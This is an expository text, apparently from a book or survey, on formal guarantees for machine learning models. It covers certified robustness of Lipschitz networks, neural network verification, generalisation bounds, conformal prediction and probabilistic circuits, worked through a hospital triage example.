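Researchers often test these networks at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph contains 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, which a computer usually stores in steps of 1/255. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or every value to change by about two thirds of a step. A margin of 0.4 is twice what this test requires.

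A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 in the worst direction reduced the margin to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

The triage model can use the same idea to meet the hospital's second requirement, that the log-odds of the disease change by at most 0.4 per degree. The developers can multiply the temperature by 0.4 and pass it to a 1-Lipschitz network whose single output is the log-odds. The requirement then holds for every patient, whatever the test result. But the network can't use much of the information in the temperature reading, as the simple model of the disease showed.

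Language models are harder to limit in this way. Most are transformers, a type of network that relies on attention layers. These layers compute how much each word should influence the others by multiplying parts of the input. The products can grow without limit, so standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

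Programming mistakes can also make a certificate false. Some programs estimate the most a matrix can stretch its input by applying the matrix repeatedly to a trial vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, a trial vector with two equal entries gives an estimate of 1.58 after one step, although the true value is 2. The certificate divides by this estimate, so its radius is about 26 per cent too large. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers who wrote a formally verified certifier found exploitable flaws in the reference code of a well-known method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although the researchers could find adversarial examples within that distance.

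### Proving properties of a trained network

Developers who already have a network can try to prove that it meets a requirement with its present weights. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the network has two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x)

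y = h₁ − h₂

The developers want to prove that y stays above −0.5. Over this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that y lies between −1 and 2. The proof fails because the lower bound of −1 is below −0.5, although y really lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x = −1, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x = 1, and x can't have both values at once.

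Branch and bound divides the problem into parts and computes the bounds again for each part. When x lies between −1 and 0, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ is 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. When x lies between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 1 and 2 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. Both lower bounds are above −0.5, which completes the proof. If the proof had failed on either part, the program would have divided that part again or looked for an input that breaks the requirement. Each round can double the number of parts, and because verification is NP-complete, probably no method avoids this kind of growth on every network.

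Better tools also use tighter bounds. They give each unit an upper and a lower bound that are linear functions of the input, instead of a plain interval, so the bounds reflect that h₁ and h₂ rise together. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that programs combining linear bounds with branch and bound again did best in the field's annual contest.

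The largest network in the contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a large language model. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 values in the image. But a network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. On two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 categories, the same program proved 127 of 200 properties, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 unsettled. It had 100 seconds for each property, and the people who chose the properties had already removed those that a simpler method could prove.

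The contest also shows why it can be better to build a property in. It included 50 questions about whether networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions were monotone. Four programs found counterexamples to all 50, whereas a network that is monotone by construction would have none. The organisers had not yet received a description of how the proposers chose these questions, so this many counterexamples may not be typical.

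The programs that produce these proofs contain mistakes, so a reported proof may be wrong. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about small transformers for images, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may have been right, but it gave ten faulty answers elsewhere. The people who set these questions removed most of those with counterexamples, and they warn that the test may therefore miss errors. Vibecheck, in second place, had no faulty answers in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers eventually want every program to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the original program.

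Developers can make the proof easier through certified training, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs for each example and includes the worst outputs that these bounds allow in the loss. Training then favours weights for which the bounds are tight. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that one of the contest's organisers trained in this way. One network classified 83.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent when every colour value could change by up to two steps. A wider version classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3 per cent. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on 14 per cent of the photographs for the wider network, so that network may be more robust than anyone has proved.

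### Where the accuracy goes

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reported what appear to be the best certified accuracies of 2025 and 2026 for Lipschitz networks. Their training method moves each weight matrix from one orthogonal matrix to another, so it doesn't have to recompute the matrix from other parameters. This allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

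| Photographs | Certified radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 and more than 85 per cent of ImageNet, so the loss of accuracy is moderate on the small photographs and very large on ImageNet. The radius of 1 on ImageNet and the radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 both come to about two thirds of a step per value when spread evenly over an image, because an ImageNet photograph contains far more values (150,528).

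This loss of accuracy occurs when developers train the network to have large margins as well as limited sensitivity. Limiting sensitivity alone needn't reduce accuracy, since dividing all the scores of an L-Lipschitz network by L produces a 1-Lipschitz network that gives every image the same label. But this also divides the margins by L, so the certified radii may be tiny. A network trained for large margins can't rely on faint details that distinguish one breed of dog from another, because its scores can change only gradually. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, no classifier can certify both at a radius greater than d/2. Hu and colleagues trained the same design on ImageNet separately for each radius, and raising the radius from 36/255 to 1 reduced ordinary accuracy from 57 to 41 per cent.

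Some of the loss in accuracy comes from limited network size and training data, both of which developers can increase. Certain 1-Lipschitz networks can in theory approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but in practice they often fit even their training data poorly. When Hu and colleagues made their network four times as wide, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 of the ImageNet categories rose from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers didn't help. On CIFAR-10, adding artificially generated images to the training set raised one network's certified accuracy from 73.2 to 79.2 per cent. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points, so each further gain of that size would require twice as much data.

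Interval bounds can also lead certified training to make unnecessary changes to a network. In the two-unit example, the lower bound on y was −1, a value y can't reach. Training on such bounds would change the weights to prevent this impossible result, even if that made the network less accurate.

To gain speed, Hu and colleagues approximate part of each update and use low-precision arithmetic, so their matrices are only approximately orthogonal between corrections at the end of each pass through the data. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificates' validity then depends on the arithmetic throughout the whole process. These errors are probably small, but a developer who needs a strict guarantee should compute an upper bound on the finished network's constant and use that bound in the certificate.

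### What small changes leave out

Many researchers doubt that these guarantees cover failures that matter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for real attackers who needed to make changes that people couldn't see, and found none. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or choose a different picture. The paper also objects to giving up accuracy on ordinary inputs for robustness. In one of its comparisons, the defended model is a better choice than the undefended one only if the expected attackers are present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

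*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) responds to the objection that a limit on distance is both too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because it assumes that they control every pixel. It argues that robustness to small changes is a foundation for other kinds of robustness. Nobody can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough to prove anything about it, but any reasonable definition would include tiny changes to the pixels, so a network that fails on those changes also fails the broader requirement.

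This is a good reason to care about small changes, but it doesn't show that certifying them makes larger failures less likely. The reply is much stronger when the distance between inputs has a clear meaning. A thermometer can be wrong by 0.1 °C, so limiting how much this can change the triage model's output addresses an error that happens every day. Distance between photographs has no such clear meaning, as the striped shirt example showed.

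Researchers have begun to verify more realistic changes to images. One benchmark in the 2026 contest joined a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that slants the digits. Programs had to determine whether the label stays the same across a range of slants. Six programs settled all 72 questions, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight. However, the proofs cover only the slanted digits that the second network can produce. Another benchmark used indoor scenes from a moving camera, and four programs proved 93 of its 100 properties. The camera moved only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turned a tiny fraction of a degree, which a robot would exceed almost immediately.

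Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk if users expect more than a certificate provides. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks could have a certified radius of 0.141 on every photograph and still report cancer when a doctor draws a circle around a harmless mole, because the circle changes the photograph by much more than 0.141.

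## What can a sample of data guarantee about any model?

The hospital can use a sample of patients with known diagnoses to calculate an upper limit on the model's error rate. It can also meet its third requirement by turning the model's answers into sets of possible diagnoses that include the correct one for at least 90 per cent of patients. Both methods work for any model, however badly designed, as long as future patients come from the same source as the sample.

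### Counting errors on fresh examples

Suppose developers test a finished classifier on n independent examples that they didn't use to build it. Let ê be the share it gets wrong, and let e be its error rate on all the cases that the examples represent. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test result is better than the truth by t or more:

P(ê ≤ e − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples. If the classifier gets 5 per cent of them wrong, the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is at most about 6.2 per cent. This method gives too low a limit for at most one test sample in 20. To halve the margin, the developers would need four times as many examples. Hoeffding's inequality covers any score with a limited range, so its limit is higher than necessary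 for counts of errors. A calculation based on the binomial distribution gives a limit of about 5.4 per cent.

The limit holds for any number of parameters, but only if the developers chose the model before the test. If they test 1,000 models and keep the best one, its low error rate may be partly luck. They can allow for this by dividing the 5 per cent chance of a mistake equally among the models, which replaces ln 20 with ln 20,000 and raises the limit from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent.

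### Failures too rare to see

Testing may miss some failures. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, developers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 1 per cent after 300 tests and one in a million after three million. Establishing the one-in-a-million bound with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 trillion tests, because the inequality does not account for the low variance of rare-event counts.

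An emergency department that sees 200 patients a day would need 41 years to see three million. By then, its patients, its thermometers and probably the disease would have changed. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million tests. If the developers repaired the fault, they would have a new model and would generally have to start counting again. A simulator could supply millions of cases in an afternoon, but the limit would apply only to simulated patients. This is why the hospital's rule about patients with a positive test and a fever needs a proof.

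### Bounds from the training data

A held-out test uses labelled examples that could have improved the model. A generalisation bound is instead an upper limit on the model's error on new cases, calculated from the training data. Researchers have also wanted such bounds because they might explain why large networks do well on new cases at all.

The basic bound extends the calculation for 1,000 models. Before seeing the data, the developer gives every possible model h a share P(h), with the shares adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

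e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where ê(h) is now its error rate on m independent training examples. Because the bound covers all the models at once, it covers whichever one training produces.

With equal shares, the bound is useless for most neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the square root is about 15, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below roughly 1,500 per cent. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Older measures of complexity have the same problem because they grow with the number of parameters.

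The guarantee can improve if the developer gives larger shares to models with short descriptions, roughly 2⁻ᵏ for a model that compresses to k bits. If the trained network compresses to 1,000 bytes, the square root falls to about 0.24. This still adds 24 percentage points to the training error, but the result is informative for a task with ten categories, where guessing is wrong 90 per cent of the time. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits 50,000 examples by luck.

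PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply a similar idea to networks with random weights. Training returns a probability distribution over weights, and the penalty depends on how far this distribution is from one the developer fixed beforehand. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy searched for the distribution with the best bound and obtained an informative bound for a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that many later bounds also apply only to randomised or compressed versions of a network and may not hold for the original.

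A short prompt is easier to bound than a whole network. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 examples to choose a prompt for an existing language model, and the prompt has 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If all such prompts get equal shares, the penalty is 52 percentage points. If the developer instead sets the shares with a language model that gives each token of the chosen prompt a probability of about 5 per cent, the penalty falls to 28 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) investigates how to choose these shares to improve bounds.

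### Language models

The earliest informative bounds for language models treated each document as one example. There were so few documents that researchers had to compress the models until they produced ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example instead, using a different inequality that allows for dependence between tokens in a document. Its bounds are informative for models with up to 70 billion parameters, compressed only by storing each weight in fewer bits. However, they apply directly only to new continuations of passages from the training data, not to new passages.

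*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. In a typical example, the loss on the training text is about 2, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of around 14 per cent. The bound adds 1.8 to the loss, which lowers the guaranteed probability to around 2 per cent. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give 0.002 per cent, so the bound is far from vacuous. However, it covers only text prediction, and a model that predicts text well can still give dangerous medical advice.

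Informative bounds can also be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for the old model GPT-2 Small. That is slightly below the 15.62 bits for random guessing and about twice the measured loss of 7.37 bits. With less calibration data, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing.

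The most useful recent result is about correct answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The bound loosens as the description of the changes to the base model gets longer, but the base model itself does not count, so they kept that description short. They first trained a teacher model with many adjustable numbers, then trained a student with far fewer to imitate it, and rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values.

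The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy, and their changes compressed to less than a ten-thousandth of the size on average. At 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy and exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 per cent. The bound was tightest for database queries, where the training set had 2.5 million examples. Training the small set of numbers directly, without a teacher, gave bounds that were 15 per cent lower on average.

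These numbers are impressive for a bound based on training data, but the guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the training questions. It also requires that the base model did not depend on the training questions. Several of the question collections were public before Qwen3.5 appeared, so some may have been in its pretraining data, which would weaken the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that the method works for much larger models.

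Testing the model on new data would have been simpler. Zhu and colleagues show in an appendix that the penalty for the model's description disappears if the developer fixes the model before collecting new labelled questions. With 10,000 new questions, Hoeffding's margin is 1.2 percentage points, even for the uncompressed teacher. The questions can also come from a different source, and the bound then applies to that source. For a hospital that wants to approve a finished model, testing on new data is nearly always better. Bounds computed from the training data are more useful when labelled examples are very scarce, or for studying why a training method works.

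### Conformal prediction

A low error rate doesn't help a doctor see which of a model's answers are doubtful. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, which is larger when the prediction is less certain. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction, which has four steps.

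1. Train a model, and keep n examples with known answers for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the true answer.
3. For a target error rate α, let q be the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, report every possible answer.
4. For a new input, report every answer whose score is at most q.

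With 99 calibration patients and a 10 per cent error target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the triage model reports every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 0.3. The set is therefore "yes or no" for a patient with a predicted 47 per cent chance of disease, and just "no" for one with a 5 per cent chance. Like temperature scaling, the method leaves the weights alone and fits one number to held-out data, but it also has a theorem that, under its assumptions, bounds the average error rate.

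The proof assumes that the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The developers trained the model on other patients, so the 100 scores for the true answers are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The reported set contains the true answer exactly when that score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This happens when its rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90/100.

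For other values of n and α, rounding up can raise average coverage slightly, but without ties it stays between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 99 patients, these bounds are 90 and 91 per cent. Ties can raise coverage above the upper bound.

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration samples as well as new patients. A hospital draws only one calibration sample, so its coverage may be higher or lower than this average. With 99 calibration patients, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 6 per cent of such samples would give coverage below 85 per cent. With 1,000 calibration patients, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent.

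A hospital that wants more certainty can use a higher threshold, which will make the sets larger. If it takes the 95th smallest score out of 99 instead of the 90th, coverage will be at least 90 per cent for about 97 per cent of calibration samples. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes a similar guarantee that Vladimir Vovk, one of the method's inventors, derived from Hoeffding's inequality in 2012.

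### Averages over patients

The main weakness is that coverage can differ greatly between patients. If the sets contain the truth for 95 per cent of nine tenths of the patients but only 45 per cent of the remaining tenth, the average is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent

The sets meet the hospital's requirement, although they are wrong for more than half of the smaller group. In triage, that group could be the patients with the disease. If 10 per cent of patients have the disease, a model that predicts "no" for everybody has 90 per cent coverage and misses every case.

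Ideally, coverage would be 90 per cent for each combination of age, temperature and other readings. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is impossible without assumptions about the data. When readings are continuous, the calibration sample almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the new patient's readings. Similar patients help only if small differences in the readings make little difference to the outcome, which is itself an assumption about the data. For numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure, any method with this guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length at almost all combinations of continuous readings.

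The program can trivially meet the individual requirement by ignoring the patient and reporting every possible answer 90 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. Each patient then has a 90 per cent chance of getting a set that contains the correct answer, but the doctor learns nothing from it.

Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, 95 per cent coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the patients. Aiming for 99.5 per cent coverage overall achieves this. Errors then affect at most 0.5 per cent of patients, and even if all of these patients belong to one group containing a tenth of the total, that group's error rate is at most 5 per cent. This kind of trivial solution usually gives very wide intervals, but they proved that no method can do essentially better without making assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*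 (2025) continues the search for weaker requirements that are still useful.

### Partial remedies

The requirement becomes manageable if the hospital names the groups in advance. It can calibrate separately for older and younger patients, using 99 of each, and the proof applies within each group. It can also calibrate by diagnosis, setting the threshold for "yes" from patients who had the disease and the threshold for "no" from those who didn't. This prevents the model from reaching its target by missing every case. But if 10 per cent of patients have the disease, finding 99 of them takes about 990 patients with known diagnoses, and dividing the groups further by age or sex requires more.

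Another remedy, for a known covariate shift, is to weight the calibration scores. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of MRI scans in which half of the calibration patients are infants, although infants make up only 5 per cent of patients once the model is in use. Each infant's score gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the program calculates the threshold from the weighted scores. The theorem still holds if the weights are right and the relation between scans and diseases has not changed. However, weighting makes the sample less informative, so 200 calibration patients, half of them infants, provide about as much information as 110 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of patient missing from the calibration sample.

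Some errors are a matter of degree. The prostate cancer system described earlier could mark too little of the affected tissue, and a set of possible labels doesn't show how much it missed. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of tumour pixels that a model misses. The developers lower the threshold for marking a pixel until the average loss on the calibration images is slightly below the target. For a loss between 0 and 1, a target of 10 per cent and 1,000 images, that average must be at most 9.91 per cent. The loss must never rise as the model marks more pixels. Marking the whole image would meet the target, so the developers also have to check how much healthy tissue the model marks.

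This limit is also an average over calibration samples. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) developed a stricter version that keeps the risk below the target with a stated probability and can also limit the average loss over the worst cases. In a tumour experiment, the stricter version kept the risk below the target with the required probability of 80 per cent. A method that controlled the risk only on average exceeded the target for more than 20 per cent of calibration samples.

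Researchers have also adapted conformal prediction to written answers. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes a program that splits a language model's answer into separate claims, gives each a risk score, and removes those above a threshold. Calibration on checked answers sets the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, no false claim remains. Removing every claim would also meet this guarantee, so a developer needs to measure how much of each answer is left.

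The guarantee also depends on who or what checks the claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows a second model to judge whether a reference text supports each claim. The guarantee then applies to that model's judgments, which may be wrong. Another approach, set out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), collects several answers so that at least one is probably correct, but the user still has to work out which. The standard version uses one threshold for every question, so good coverage on easy questions can hide poor coverage on hard ones.

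### Guarantees without a design

All these guarantees apply to finished models because the calculations use little information about them. The held-out test uses only the number of errors, and the conformal proof uses only the ranks of the scores. For example, a model could ignore every reading and give each patient a 10 per cent chance of disease. The score for the true answer is 0.1 for a healthy patient and 0.9 for a sick one. If at least 10 of the 99 calibration patients are sick, the 90th smallest score is 0.9 and the program reports "yes or no" for everybody. If fewer are sick, it reports "no" for everybody. Average coverage is still at least 90 per cent.

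A better model would meet the same target with smaller prediction sets, so developers can compare designs by set size. But they have to build the models first, and a large average size doesn't show whether to add another blood test, collect more data or change the architecture. Huang found that small models tend to give uninformative sets, and improved the sets by using a larger model's predictions. The improvement came from additional knowledge about the task, which the conformal theorem could not provide.

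Compression bounds have influenced design a little more, since they led Zhu and colleagues to train models with very small changes. But a short description can be wrong about fevers as easily as a long one. Calibration also can't meet the hospital's fourth requirement, the probability of disease when the temperature is missing, because adding a threshold to a classifier's output doesn't give the classifier a distribution over temperatures.

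## How does a probabilistic circuit answer questions exactly?

To meet the hospital's fourth requirement, the triage model must use a joint distribution that a computer can sum over missing temperatures. A probabilistic circuit builds one by multiplying and adding small distributions, each over one or a few variables. If the developer follows two rules about which parts to combine, one pass through the circuit gives the exact probability of any set of readings, no matter which others are missing.

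### Inputs, products and sums

A circuit has three kinds of node. An input node contains a simple distribution, such as an 80 per cent chance of a positive test or a bell curve for temperature, and returns the probability of the patient's reading. A product node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed into it. A sum node multiplies each of those values by a weight and adds the results. If c stands for any node that feeds into node n, the value of n for a set of readings x is

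input node: pₙ(x) = fₙ(x)

product node: pₙ(x) = Π p_c(x)

sum node: pₙ(x) = Σ θ_c p_c(x), where every θ_c ≥ 0 and Σ θ_c = 1

Here fₙ is the input node's distribution. The computer evaluates the nodes in order, from the inputs to a single output node, whose value is the joint probability of the readings.

A small circuit for the triage model has one sum node, two product nodes and six input nodes. The numbers are invented for illustration and differ from those in the earlier triage model.

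| | Weight | Chance of disease (D) | Chance of a positive test (T) | Chance of a fever (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Second product | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

We can think of the two products as two groups of patients, a mostly ill group with 30 per cent of patients and a mostly healthy group with 70 per cent. D, T and F are independent within each group, but not across all patients, because a positive test makes it more likely that the patient belongs to the mostly ill group. Overall, 34 per cent of patients have the disease and 31 per cent test positive. If having the disease and testing positive were independent, about 10.5 per cent of patients would do both, but the circuit gives 22.3 per cent.

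Larger circuits stack many layers of sums and products, which makes them much more compact than a plain list of groups. For example, a product of ten sum nodes with two inputs each has 20 weights, but multiplying it out gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms.

### Leaving out the temperature

Suppose a patient has a positive test and a fever. The probability of disease is P(D, T, F) divided by P(T, F). All three values are known for the numerator, so the circuit gives

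0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1526

The denominator requires a sum over both possible values of D. In the first product, the input node for D returns 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", which add up to 1. The same is true in the second product. We can therefore do the whole sum by setting the input nodes for D to 1:

0.3 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.182

The probability of disease is 0.1526 / 0.182, or about 0.84.

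If nobody took the patient's temperature, we also set the input nodes for F to 1. The numerator becomes

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.223

and the denominator becomes

0.3 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.31

so the probability of disease is about 0.72. A longer calculation confirms this. Among patients with a positive test, 59 per cent have a fever and an 84 per cent chance of disease, and 41 per cent have no fever and a 55 per cent chance. The average is again 72 per cent.

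Many developers fill in a missing reading with its most common value. Only 35 per cent of patients in this circuit have a fever, so these developers would record "no fever" and calculate a 55 per cent chance of disease for the patient. The circuit can calculate the chance without a temperature reading, and developers don't have to train a separate model for each combination of missing readings.

The same method works for a reading that is only partly known. If a nurse writes "over 38" and the input node contains a bell curve, the node returns the area under the curve above 38 °C. The earlier triage model calculated its 29 per cent chance of a fever from such areas.

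A positive test and a fever also change the weights of the two groups. The first group's share rises from 0.3 to 0.168 / 0.182, or 0.92. Peharz shows that updating every sum node in this way produces a new circuit for the conditional distribution, which can answer further questions about the same patient. Similar passes through the circuit compute the averages of all the variables and their covariances.

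### Why the method is exact

Setting input nodes to 1 gives the right answer if the circuit is decomposable and smooth. Both properties concern a node's scope, the set of variables its value depends on. A circuit is decomposable if no two nodes that feed into the same product share a variable. It is smooth if all the nodes that feed into the same sum have the same scope.

To see why these rules are enough, let z be the missing readings and y the known ones, and start at the output. If the output is a sum node, then

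Σ_z Σ_c θ_c p_c(y, z) = Σ_c θ_c Σ_z p_c(y, z)

because the order of addition doesn't matter. The sum over the missing readings has moved from the sum node to the nodes that feed into it.

Now take a product of two nodes, a and b. Decomposability means that each missing variable belongs to only one of them. Let z₁ be the missing variables in a and z₂ those in b, and divide the known readings in the same way. While we add over z₁, b doesn't change, so we can take it outside that sum:

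Σ_z₁ Σ_z₂ a(y₁, z₁) b(y₂, z₂) = (Σ_z₁ a(y₁, z₁)) × (Σ_z₂ b(y₂, z₂))

The sum has again moved one layer down. Repeating these two steps moves it to the input nodes, where the probabilities of a single missing variable add up to 1. For continuous readings, the same argument works with integrals. The computer uses each connection once, so the time grows in proportion to the number of connections.

The method can fail without decomposability. Suppose a product node has two input nodes for F, one giving fever a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.2. The product node's value is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 with a fever and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 without one, so the correct sum is 0.38. The method sets both input nodes to 1 and gives 1 instead. In a large circuit, there may be no fast alternative. For example, if each X is 0 or 1, the product (X₁ + X₂)(X₂ + X₃) is positive exactly when "(X₁ or X₂) and (X₂ or X₃)"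 is true. Adding up such products over all values of the variables is a counting problem, and Vergari and colleagues use this kind of circuit to show that computing the sum can be #P-hard.

A circuit that isn't smooth is easier to repair. Suppose the developer leaves the input node for F out of the second product in the triage circuit. The second product then contributes its full value twice when we add over F, once with a fever and once without. The correct probability of disease after a positive test is

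(0.216 + 2 × 0.007) / (0.24 + 2 × 0.07) = 0.61

but setting the remaining input node for F to 1 still gives 0.72. The developer can fix this by adding an input node that returns 1 for either value of F and 2 when F is missing. Such repairs never change the circuit's value for complete readings, and they increase its size by at most a polynomial factor. They don't work for a continuous variable with no upper or lower limit, because the new node would have to return infinity.

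Vergari and colleagues also prove the converse, that a circuit must be smooth and decomposable if this method gives the right answer for every choice of weights and input distributions. A circuit that lacks either property might still allow another fast method for particular questions.

Answering a question takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, but the circuit may have to be very large. Because inference is hard in general, some distributions almost certainly have no small circuit that follows both rules.

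### A common framework

In the 1960s, researchers had models with fast exact inference, such as tree-shaped networks of variables and hidden Markov models, which describe sequences. But these models could represent only fairly simple distributions. In 2003, Adnan Darwiche described arithmetic circuits, which turn the calculations for a graphical model into a network of sums and products.

In *Sum-Product Networks*, Poon and Domingos (2012) asked under what general conditions a model's normalising constant is tractable. This constant is the sum of the model's values, and dividing by it makes them add up to one. Their answer was a network of sums and products that satisfies two conditions, one identical to smoothness and the other slightly weaker than decomposability. They trained such networks directly on data, and in their experiments these filled in missing parts of images better than the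 best deep networks of the time.

Sum-product networks also allowed weights that don't add up to one. Peharz later showed that neither relaxation makes much difference. The weights of a smooth and decomposable circuit can be normalised without changing its structure or the distribution it represents. A circuit that satisfies only the weaker condition has a decomposable equivalent that is larger by at most a factor proportional to the number of variables.

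By 2020, researchers had proposed many related models under different names, including cutset networks, AND/OR graphs and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. That year, Vergari and colleagues proposed probabilistic circuits as a common framework for them, in a manuscript that remains unfinished. They compare models by their structural properties, so a proof about smooth and decomposable circuits applies to every model that can be translated into one. *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits* (Van den Broeck and Choi, 2023) describes circuits as an assembly language for tractable reasoning, because many kinds of logical and probabilistic models can be translated into them.

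### The most probable explanation

Sometimes a doctor wants the most likely combination of all the unknown values, called the most probable explanation, instead of a probability for each. A computer can find this combination in one pass by replacing every sum with a maximum, but only if the circuit has a further property.

A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete set of readings, at most one input to each sum node is above zero. (This doesn't mean the model's predictions are certain.) Adding such inputs gives the same result as taking the largest, so each sum node already acts as a maximum. The inputs to a product node share no variables, so the computer can maximise each one separately. It then traces back through the circuit to collect the values that produced the maximum.

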